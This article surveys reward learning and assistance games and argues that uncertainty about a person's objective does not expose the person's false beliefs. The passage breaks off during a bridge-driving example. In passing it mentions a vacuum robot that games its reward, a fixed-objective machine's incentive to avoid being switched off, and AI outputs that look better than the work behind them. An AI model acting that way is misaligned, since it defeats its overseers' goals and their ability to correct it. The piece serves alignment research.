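# Reward learning when human beliefs are false: why uncertainty about the objective does not correct the human

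## How machines learn an objective from people and stay uncertain about it

In reward learning, a machine works out what a person wants from what the person does. In the older approach, a programmer writes the goal down, but written goals tend to leave things out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

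The machine tries to learn the person's objective, or reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. A signal is anything the person does that the machine treats as evidence of the objective, such as a demonstration, a choice between two options, a shove that moves a robot's arm, a reward function typed into a file, or a press of the off switch. Many methods spread probability over several possible objectives and revise the probabilities as signals come in. Their designers hoped that a machine in this state would stay cautious and open to correction. Whether it also copes with a person who is wrong about the world depends on what the machine is uncertain about and what its designers fixed in advance.

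### Acting on a known objective

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step when outcomes can depend on chance. It has a set of states, which are the ways the world can be, and a set of actions. The dynamics, written T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. Many versions add a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less, and others end after a fixed number of steps. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

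A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Q* depends on both reward and dynamics. For example, the value of stepping onto a frozen lake depends on how much the walker wants to reach the far shore (reward) and how likely the ice is to hold (dynamics).

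### Working back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of planning, which derives behaviour from a decision process that includes a reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced it in 1998, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that control engineers had formulated essentially the same problem in the 1960s. In the paper's formulation, the algorithm is given every element of the decision process except the reward and, in some versions, the dynamics.

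Behaviour alone rarely reveals which objective a person has. Someone who walks to the kitchen may want coffee, water, or a rest from the desk. Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. An objective is identifiable if enough of the available kind of evidence would single it out. If two objectives predict the same evidence, no amount of it can distinguish them.

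The machine also needs an assumption about how a person's objective produces the person's signals, a behavioural model. The simplest would be that people always take the best option, but then one clumsy move would rule out the true objective for good. Most of the field uses a softer assumption, the Boltzmann-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a general form. If r(c) is the reward of whatever option c leads to, a person with objective r picks c with probability

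P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ the person had. For a choice made in the middle of a longer task, Q*(s, a) takes the place of r(c). People who follow this formula choose better options more often than worse ones, and their errors become rarer as the difference in value grows.

The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. It is an inverse temperature, so a higher temperature, 1/β, means more erratic choices. If one of two options is worth a point more than the other, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1, and about 95% at β = 3. The probability of a mistake approaches zero as β grows without limit. Notation varies between papers. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) divides by a parameter λ rather than multiplying by β, so a λ near zero means near-perfect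 choice, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use λ in the opposite sense.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that the person's reward is, on average, within some margin ε of the best available. Of the distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution adds the least further information, and a larger ε means a smaller β. This makes it a reasonable default for a modeller who knows little, but it does not show that people really choose this way. Someone also has to pick β. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), researchers often use one fixed, heuristic value for every type of signal, and setting it too high is especially harmful because the machine then treats slips as deliberate choices. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the behavioural model and how the signals really arise.

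With a behavioural model in hand, the machine can apply Bayes' theorem. It begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate objective before any signal arrives. After it observes a choice c, it multiplies each prior by the probability that a person with that objective would have chosen c, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The outcome is the posterior, which shifts with each choice the person makes. For example, a machine might start with even odds on two objectives. Under one, tea is worth one point more than coffee to the person, and under the other it is worth one point less. With β = 1, one choice of tea raises the probability of the tea objective from 50% to 73%, a second raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. With β = 3, a single choice of tea raises it to 95%, so a higher β makes the machine both learn and lose its uncertainty faster.

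Exact posteriors can be computed only in a few special cases, and for years the approximations worked only on small problems. Bajgar and colleagues approximate a distribution over Q* directly, which avoids solving the planning problem again for each candidate reward. They report the first Bayesian method of this kind to train from raw pixels, on two Atari games among other tasks. They still use the Boltzmann model of behaviour, as does *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which deals with a set of demonstrators whose objectives may differ.

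### Comparisons and other signals

Chatbots learn mostly from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a language model produces pairs of alternative answers and a person marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these verdicts, and developers then train the language model further towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version as three processes in a loop: the machine acts, people compare short segments of what it did, and the reward function is refitted to their answers. With only two options the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

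P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

so the verdict depends only on the gap between the two rewards.

RLHF in this form usually produces one best-fitting reward model and no posterior. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) count this among its weaknesses in *AssistanceZero*. Raters score single replies, and they tend to score a reply that asks a clarifying question or hedges lower than one that guesses. Training therefore discourages the behaviour that uncertainty about the user's goal should produce.

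Jeon and colleagues showed that demonstrations, comparisons and many unusual kinds of signal fit the same formula. For each signal, the formula requires specifying which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Signal | Options the person had | What the choice counts in favour of |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The chosen behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every course of action the person could have shown | The course shown |
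| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Written reward function | Every reward function the designer could have written | The behaviour that the written function produces |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | Stopping at that moment, over carrying on |

The last row shows that the machine can learn a lot from very little information. A person who hits the switch could have left it alone, so the machine infers that its planned action was worth less than doing nothing, and it can use that inference in later tasks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this scheme, to model six types of feedback. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't see the list of options for most signals, so they have to guess it, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

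### The case for staying uncertain

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that machines should be uncertain about their objective. Most AI methods assume a definite objective and optimise it. A capable machine will pursue that objective even if it is wrong, and almost any objective gives it a reason to stay switched on, because it can achieve nothing when it is off. Russell proposed three principles for designing machines differently. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues note that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning implements these principles.

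By Bayes' theorem, a machine that gives an objective a prior probability of 1 will keep it at 1 whatever the person does, so it learns nothing about its goal when the person shouts "stop". If it gives even a little weight to the possibility that its plan is bad, the shout is evidence that lowers its confidence in the plan. Asking before acting also becomes useful, since the answer might change what the machine does. The off-switch game, a small model from 2017 in which a machine chooses whether to let a person turn it off, formalizes this reasoning as a theorem.

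Uncertainty alone does not make a machine careful, though. Suppose it gives a shortcut a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 50. The expected gain is 0.49 points, and a machine that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut just as it would if it were sure of gaining 0.49. Planning under a spread of objectives is the same as planning for their average, unless the machine can learn more before it commits to an action or follows a rule that gives bad possibilities more weight than the average does. Inverse reward design relies on such a rule, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning relies on the chance to learn more. Shah also mentions a drawback of caution, which is that a machine that is very unsure what people want is not much use to them.

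### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design addresses the case where a person has written the goal down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward function that favours quick arrival and discourages driving on grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function doesn't score it sensibly, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

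Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written function as a signal. Their assumption is that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let w be the function Alice wrote, r her true objective and M the environment she wrote it for. Let V(w; r, M) be the true reward, on average, that a robot earns in M when it acts on w. The likelihood is then

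P(w | r, M) ∝ exp(β · V(w; r, M))

This is the Boltzmann formula again. The options are now whole reward functions, and β measures how good Alice is at writing them. Bayes' theorem turns the formula around:

P(r | w, M) ∝ [exp(β · V(w; r, M)) / Z(r)] · P(r)

The term Z(r) adds up exp(β · V) over all the functions Alice might have written instead. Calculating it takes a lot of computation because each function requires solving a separate planning problem, so the paper offers two approximations. The first uses a limited sample of the alternatives. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave in M under w, then treats that behaviour as though Alice had demonstrated it β times.

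Two candidate objectives can agree about targets, dirt and grass while one gives lava no reward or penalty and the other penalises it heavily. Because M contains no lava, the robot's behaviour there would earn the same true reward under both candidates, whatever function Alice wrote. V and Z are therefore the same for both, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior keeps the two candidates in the same proportions as the prior. Alice's function provides information about grass, because M contains grass, but none about lava.

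Averaging over this posterior would discard the uncertainty, so the robot instead draws a sample of objectives from it and picks the route whose worst score across the sample is best. Some objectives in the sample penalise lava, so the robot goes round it. Comparing worst scores requires a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function changes its scores but not the preferences it expresses. In the paper's tests, setting the zero at the average behaviour from the training environment worked best.

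*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in a grid world named Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The robot that inferred Alice's objective and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than one that obeyed the written function. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings on lava, one of them indicating a target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and worked from 50-dimensional raw observations. It still did better than the obedient robot, although every approach did much worse when Alice had defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier. Alice was simulated, and in the simpler tests the experimenters drew her reward function at random, so the results test the inference but don't show how real engineers make mistakes. The paper acknowledges that its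 error model is simple and treats mistakes as independent, so it cannot represent systematic bias, and that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

In this method, the robot is uncertain only about the true objective r. It receives everything else as fixed input, including the environment M that Alice designed for, the dynamics of M, and a model of how a robot would behave in M under any given reward function. Alice relied on that same model when she chose which reward function to write. The robot also receives the set of functions she might have written, the value of β and the prior over objectives. The method can allow for Alice having overlooked lava because the researchers tell the robot which environment she had in mind, rather than leaving the robot to infer it. The method assumes that Alice and the robot agree about how actions play out within M.

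### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2016 that plain inverse reinforcement learning has two faults as a way to build a helpful machine. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot adopts its owner's objective as its own. If it learns that its owner loves coffee, it will try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for its owner. The second, more fundamental fault is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching. People who know a machine is learning from them behave differently. For example, they slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee filters are.

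Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models reward learning as a game between a human H and a robot R. The game begins with a starting state and a reward parameter θ drawn from a distribution P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both know P₀, so they share a prior over what the human might want, and the human knows the robot's initial uncertainty. At each step, both see the current state, act, and see each other's action. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the next state is determined by the transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without separate instructions to do so.

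In the paper's example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. If she and the robot make only staples, the total is worth 92(1 − θ), while making both kinds is always worth 51. Making both is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, below 51/92. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

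The best demonstration for completing a task may not be the best for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn objectives. The robot estimated the objective better, and later performed better, when the simulated human chose demonstrations for what the robot would learn from them than when the human simply headed for the highest reward. The researchers also proved that the game reduces to a single-agent decision problem, a partially observable Markov decision process, and that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ.

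Only θ is hidden in this game, and only from the robot. Both players know the state, the available actions, the prior and the form of the reward function. To update its posterior, the robot also needs to know the human's policy, meaning how she would act for each value of θ. The theory assumes that the two can coordinate on their strategies before she learns θ, which gives the robot this knowledge. The definition contains one transition function, T, which describes how the world changes and which both players use to plan. It has no separate term for what the human thinks her actions will do. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann model also lacks such a term, because Q* is the value of an action under the real dynamics. Methods built this way can be called uncertainty-only methods because they keep a probability distribution over objectives but have no variable for what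 the person believes about the world.

### Assistance games today

Researchers now usually use the broader term "assistance games". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the simplest base case of an assistance game and counted inverse reward design as another example. He described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool. He thought that building current systems as solutions to these games would not by itself do much about the gravest risks from AI, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty were too weak.

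Much of the work since 2016 has gone into making the games solvable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the human has full information to reduce the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor. This also made it possible to relax the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Laidlaw and colleagues made the largest jump in scale, from fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in a Minecraft task where an assistant that cannot see the plan helps a person build a house. Their algorithm trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the human's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead. Paired with a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179.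 An assistant trained by imitation, roughly as chatbots are in the first stage of their training, built about 3%. Real participants rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained one 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0.

The same study tested how well eight behavioural models predict what people do. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses from plans the experimenters had supplied, so the goal behind each action was known. A model trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality predicted worst by a wide margin. It finished 96% of the house in five minutes, while the people finished 42%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted far better, and the version the study adopted combines imitation with planning. The evidence comes from one task and five players, but it suggests that the standard Boltzmann formula describes people at work rather badly. As future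 work, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a language model could train in an assistance game, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the hidden task was done.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study what a robot loses by assuming that the person acts as if alone. Their example is a block-building task with two possible target shapes. For the shape the person wants, only a sideways placement is correct; for the other, placing the next block sideways or on top would work equally well. If the robot starts with probability b on the right shape and sees a sideways placement, its posterior can rise no higher than 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes the person to be. Starting from 25%, the posterior reaches only 40%, and the robot builds the wrong shape. A robot that interprets the move as deliberate teaching can exceed this limit, and Lazarski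 and Fisac show that one round of such reasoning yields an optimal solution for a certain class of games. Their game has the same elements as the 2016 original, including a prior known to both players and one transition rule.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recast the assistance game as a signalling game, in which the informed player sends a message, here a set of preferences, and the uninformed player responds. They prove that if the person is only boundedly rational, the robot stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants, which gives the older case for uncertainty a firmer footing. Their set-up also separates two things that the Markov formulation runs together. In classical decision theory, the value a person places on an act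 x is

ν(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s))

where p(s) is how likely the person thinks each state of the world is, and u is how much the person likes the outcome that the act brings about in that state. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot learn ν directly from the person's choices, without requiring it to split into a belief p and a taste u.

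## What a false belief is and how it shows in feedback

In the formula that Benavoli and colleagues use, a mistake affects a person's signals through the belief p, even when the taste u stays the same. Suppose a woman values a bowl of noodles at 10 points, lunch at a vegetarian café at 6 and no lunch at 0, and has time for only one trip. She is 90% sure that the noodle shop is open, so heading there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points to her, and she goes. But the shop has closed for good. A machine that has data showing the closure, and assumes that she knows about it too, has to attribute her walk to something else, such as a fondness for that street.

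For reward learning, a false belief is an untrue belief about the world that affects the signals given by the person who holds it. This definition excludes many untrue beliefs. The woman may also be wrong about the capital of Australia, but that doesn't affect where she eats lunch. Even her mistake about the noodle shop would not matter if she valued the café at 12, because she would go to the café either way.

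Belief comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how sure a person must be of something false before she counts as mistaken. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the source of the restaurants in this example, represents beliefs as probabilities. It counts a walker as falsely believing that a closed noodle shop is open if the walker's probability for "open" is above 0.85. Some false beliefs are about chances, as when a walker thinks that a path gives way one time in three but it never does.

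### Would the signal change if the person saw the fact?

One test distinguishes false beliefs from most things that resemble them. The test is whether the person would give a different signal if they wanted the same thing but held the true belief instead of the false one. In symbols, it compares P(c | r, b), the probability of signal c from a person with objective r and belief b, with P(c | r, b*), where b* is the same belief with the error corrected. If the woman follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she heads for the noodle shop about 95% of the time while she thinks it is probably open, and less than 1% of the time once she knows it has closed.

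The test works only if she accepts the fact and hearing it changes nothing else about her. People also change their answers for no good reason. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who label training data failed to detect swapped preferences, and it questions the assumption that people have stable preferences to report. A single before-and-after comparison can therefore mislead, so a sound test also needs a control group that answers again without seeing the fact.

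Here is the test applied to lunch:

| Cause of the signal | Example | Fact shown | Does the signal change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | She walks to a closed noodle shop, thinking it is open | The shop has closed | Yes |
| Acknowledged ignorance | She has no idea whether the shop is open and goes to see | The shop has closed | Yes |
| Random error | She means to turn left and absent-mindedly turns right | Every restaurant's opening hours | No, slips stay as common as before |
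| Planning bias | She sets out for the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in | Every restaurant's menu and hours | No |
| Ambiguous instruction | Asked to mark the "best" lunch, she marks the cheapest, but the asker meant the tastiest | Every restaurant's menu and prices | No, only an explanation of "best" changes it |
| Unusual value | She takes the long way because she enjoys the walk | A shorter way exists | No |

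Ignorance and false belief produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires observing whether the person checks. Someone who is confidently mistaken has little or no reason to check, unlike someone who knows she is unsure. Suppose the woman can phone the noodle shop before she leaves. If she thinks it is equally likely to be open or closed, her best plan without a call is the café, worth 6 points. With a call, she gets noodles half the time and the café otherwise, which is worth 8 on average, so calling gains her 2 points. If she is 90% sure the shop is open, calling raises her expected value only from 9 to 9.6, and if she is certain, it gains her nothing.

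Rating forms can hide the difference between ignorance and false belief. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists forced answers among the common failures in preference data, because a rater who is unsure must still give a verdict, and it recommends adding an "unsure" option. That option should catch much of the ignorance raters are aware of, but it will not catch false beliefs, since a mistaken rater has no reason to choose it.

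A false belief pushes a person's feedback in the same direction each time, so its effects don't cancel out over many signals as random slips tend to. Evans and colleagues warn that a machine that treats such a pattern as noise may conclude that a person doesn't like an option when a persistent error keeps her from choosing it. Some persistent errors have nothing to do with beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels. If a rater makes errors because he is tired, giving him more facts about the answers will not address the cause.

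Temptation is a more complicated case. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. This person would probably learn nothing new from another health warning. Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and so plans to wait, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

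A false belief can still play a part in giving in to temptation. In one of their examples, Alice sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route and does not foresee that she will stop at the doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would stop, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If someone convinced Alice that she would stop, she would presumably take Beth's route. Alice's forecast of her own behaviour is a false belief, though the temptation itself is not a belief.

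The test can also distinguish between people whose behaviour looks the same. Someone who falsely thinks the noodle shop is open might take the same detour as Beth, find the shop closed and settle for the café. Someone who likes a long walk might take that route too. If all three read a notice about the closure before setting out, only the one who thought the shop was open would change route. These distinctions matter in practice because researchers have built separate algorithms for separate biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) lists some for short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, occasional noise and a wrong model of the dynamics, and warns that choosing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

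The distinction between false beliefs and ambiguous instructions is partly a matter of convenience. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that raters who share the same values may disagree about what "helpful" or "harmless" means. Strictly speaking, a rater who confidently misreads the question has a false belief about what the asker meant. This case is worth treating separately because the asker can fix it by rewording the question.

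The test does not work in some cases. Suppose a woman tells a flood-control system not to divert a river because her ancestors live in it. Her reason contains something like a belief, that the dead are present in the water, and something like a value, that the living owe them respect. She would not accept a survey of the riverbed as evidence either way, so nobody has a fact to show her. If she lost the belief, her sense of what she owes the dead would probably change too, and the comparison would no longer hold her objective fixed. The test may still apply to part of her view. If she also thinks the diversion would flood a burial ground, an engineer can show her whether it would. But a system that classed her whole refusal as a factual error would be taking a side on a question the test cannot settle.

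### What the mistake is about

How easily a person can discover a mistake depends partly on what the mistake is about. People can often correct a mistake about the present state of the world, such as whether a shop is open, with one look. In the study by Evans and colleagues, for example, the walkers know how their own movements work but may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and they revise their beliefs as they see more.

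Mistakes about the dynamics are harder to discover by looking. Someone who wrongly thinks a path is slippery can learn otherwise only by walking on it or watching someone else do so, and the belief is a reason to stay off.

A rater can also hold false beliefs about the AI system. They can be wrong about what it has done, for instance when its output looks better than the work behind it, a problem that *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses. They can also be wrong about what it can do. This matters most when they compare short clips of behaviour that stop before the task is over, because their choice then depends partly on what they expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models choices that depend on these expectations and shows that, under this model, a machine can still infer the person's goals.

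### A randomised trial with slippery ground

Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without a belief, so a randomised trial applies the counterfactual test to groups instead. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in what their members want. Shaheen, West and Zhang ran such a trial with 211 participants and published it as *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* at the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI in August 2026.

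Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into any of the 12 to 25 holes. The researchers had solved each map twice with the same rewards: −1 for a step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. In the stable version Elfie never slips, while in the slippery version each tile next to a hole carries a one-in-three chance of a slip towards it. Stepping on one of these tiles loses about 33 points on average, while each extra step of a detour loses 1, so the best route changes from a direct one to one that keeps away from the holes, even though the goal is the same.

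Shaheen and colleagues first showed all participants pictures of dry grass and of ice, then randomly assigned each person to maps of one kind. They measured how dangerous each person thought the edges were and what route the person would draw. They then randomly assigned each person to read one of two texts. One described stable ground with completely safe edges, and the other described extremely slippery tiles that slope towards the cliffs. The texts described the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, so that people would be less likely to merely comply. To measure belief, the researchers then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along an edge.

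Participants gave feedback through three games. In one, they chose between two routes. In another, they dragged points on a planned route to correct it. In the third, which the researchers based on the off switch, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped Elfie's plan at that point and forced a new one. For each game, the researchers calculated how close the person's routes came to the best routes for slippery ground and for stable ground. They expressed the result in standard deviations, and more cautious routes scored higher.

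To test whether the texts changed feedback by changing beliefs, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. On the grassy maps, people who read the stable-ground text rated the danger 1.33 standard deviations lower than people who read the slippery-ground text. Among people who read the same text, each extra standard deviation of rated danger went with feedback 0.45 standard deviations more cautious. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, −0.59, which is the change in feedback that passes through the belief. On the icy maps, the corresponding figures were −0.92, 0.36 and −0.33. Averaged over both kinds of map, the indirect effect was −0.460, with a 95% interval from −0.649 to −0.283.

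Even with rated danger held constant, the stable-ground text made feedback less cautious, by 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice. By simple addition, rated danger accounted for a little over half of the text's effect on the grassy maps and about a third on the icy ones. The rating came from a single five-point question, which may measure the belief poorly and so miss some of its influence. The texts may also have affected feedback in other ways, since one opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which both come close to telling people how to act.

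The two steps of the analysis also rest on different kinds of evidence. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the texts caused the difference in beliefs and the overall difference in feedback. But the researchers only measured the beliefs and did not assign them. A timid person might both rate the edge as dangerous and steer wide of it, even if the belief did not affect the route. Adjusting for the ratings and routes people gave before reading the text reduces this problem but does not remove it.

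Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between the three games. This is some evidence that a designer could not avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections, though it does not prove that the effect was equal. On the icy maps, feedback was also slightly more cautious in the first game people played than in the last, by about 0.17 standard deviations, although no new fact explained the change.

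About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and 97% were affiliated with Arizona State University. The two texts were drastic opposites, while real misconceptions are often subtler. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so nothing made their beliefs about the ground true or false, and nobody trained a reward learner on their feedback. The trial is good evidence that beliefs about the dynamics shape feedback, but it does not show how far a machine would go wrong by learning from people whose beliefs are false.

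### Beliefs about what the machine can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines a rater's beliefs about the system being trained. Its main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. In a clip where the car drives the cliff road perfectly, the short road looks better. Whether a rater should prefer it depends on how well the car will drive after training. If the car will sometimes swerve, a vote for the cliff road teaches it to drive where swerving is fatal.

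The usual comparison formula has no place for this, because it scores a clip by the rewards inside it. Dandekar and colleagues score each action by its advantage instead:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is like Q*, except that the policy followed after the first action need not be optimal. V(s) is the expected total when that policy also chooses the first action. An earlier model assumed that raters have the optimal policy in mind. Dandekar and colleagues instead use the policy that the rater imagines the system will follow. They add up the advantages in each clip, giving later ones less weight, and put the totals into the Boltzmann formula. In this model, two raters with the same objective can disagree about which of two clips is better because they expect the car to behave differently.

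In a study of whether real raters behave this way, 259 people each compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one car saved time and the other drove more cautiously. Before the comparisons, a third of the participants watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely. Another third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. After attention checks and a step to equalise the groups, 138 participants remained, 46 in each.

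People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. It means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. To check whether the videos had changed beliefs about the car, the researchers had GPT-4 score what participants wrote about the skills the car still needed, and the scores were lower after the crash video.

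The analysis excluded more than 40% of participants and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The researchers did not test mediation, so a vivid crash might have made people value safety more, as well as think less of the car. Still, the result agrees with the trial on slippery ground, in a different setting and for a different kind of belief. Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers tell raters about a system's known limits or show them representative samples of its current behaviour before they rate.

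They also derive a limit on the harm that a wrong belief can do. Let δ be the gap between the value a rater places on one action in one state and the value under an ideal belief, defined as one whose labels lead to the best policy that training could produce from those clips. If J is the expected total reward of a policy, then

J(policy trained on the rater's labels) ≥ J(best trainable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

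With a discount rate of 0.9, an error of one point can cause a loss of at most ten points. An error too small to change which action the rater prefers causes no loss, and when there are several errors, the largest one determines the limit. The proof assumes that raters make no random mistakes and judge one step at a time, and that the system stores a separate decision for every state and follows every label. Large neural networks do not store decisions separately, so an error about one state can spread to others. Dandekar and colleagues leave that case open.

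They explored it instead with simulated raters, on a grid of 7 by 7 squares with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent moved at random some of the time, which stood in for any lasting limit on its abilities, and each rater assumed some amount of random movement that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

| Noise the rater assumed | Real noise 0 | Real noise 0.1 | Real noise 0.3 | Real noise 0.5 |
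|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate raters did best at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, 0.1, the rater who had the noise right produced a return of 1.47, while the rater who wrongly thought the agent flawless produced 3.11. Raters who trusted a clumsy agent too much taught it to walk beside the cliffs, where it often fell. Raters who underrated a flawless agent reduced its return from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49. Larger errors were not always worse, however. When the agent's real noise was 0.5, a rater who assumed 0.1 did more harm than one who assumed none.

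## Why uncertainty about the objective does not reveal a false belief

In these studies the researchers knew roughly what people believed, because they had shaped the beliefs themselves. A machine in ordinary use has only the signals. The argument that uncertainty about the objective will not alert it to a false belief has six premises:

1. Uncertainty-only methods interpret signals through a behavioural model that has no variable for what the person believes about the world.
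2. People's signals depend on what they believe as well as on what they want.
3. The machine therefore attributes the effects of a false belief to the objective or to noise.
4. More data of the same kind makes the machine surer of the wrong objective.
5. Asking the person, or deferring to the person, means consulting someone who is still mistaken.
6. Even a machine that finds the right objective leaves the person mistaken.

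If all six hold, uncertainty about the objective neither reveals the mistake nor corrects it. The first four premises concern what the machine infers.

### A driver who avoids a bridge

In this hypothetical example, a driver makes the same trip every day and can take either of two roads. The bridge road takes 10 minutes and the valley road takes 30. If he finds the bridge closed, he loses another 100 minutes. The bridge is closed on 5% of days, so the bridge road takes 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 minutes on average. The driver thinks it is closed on 35% of days, which would make the average 10 + 0.35 × 100 = 45 minutes. He only wants to arrive quickly, so he usually takes the valley road.

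A navigation system uses the driver's trips to infer which of two objectives he has. Under "wants speed", which has a prior probability of 0.9, he cares only about travel time. Under "wants scenery", which has a prior of 0.1, the views in the valley are worth 30 minutes to him, which cancels out the time the valley road takes. The system has the true closure rate and models the driver as knowing it too. It uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2/15 per minute.

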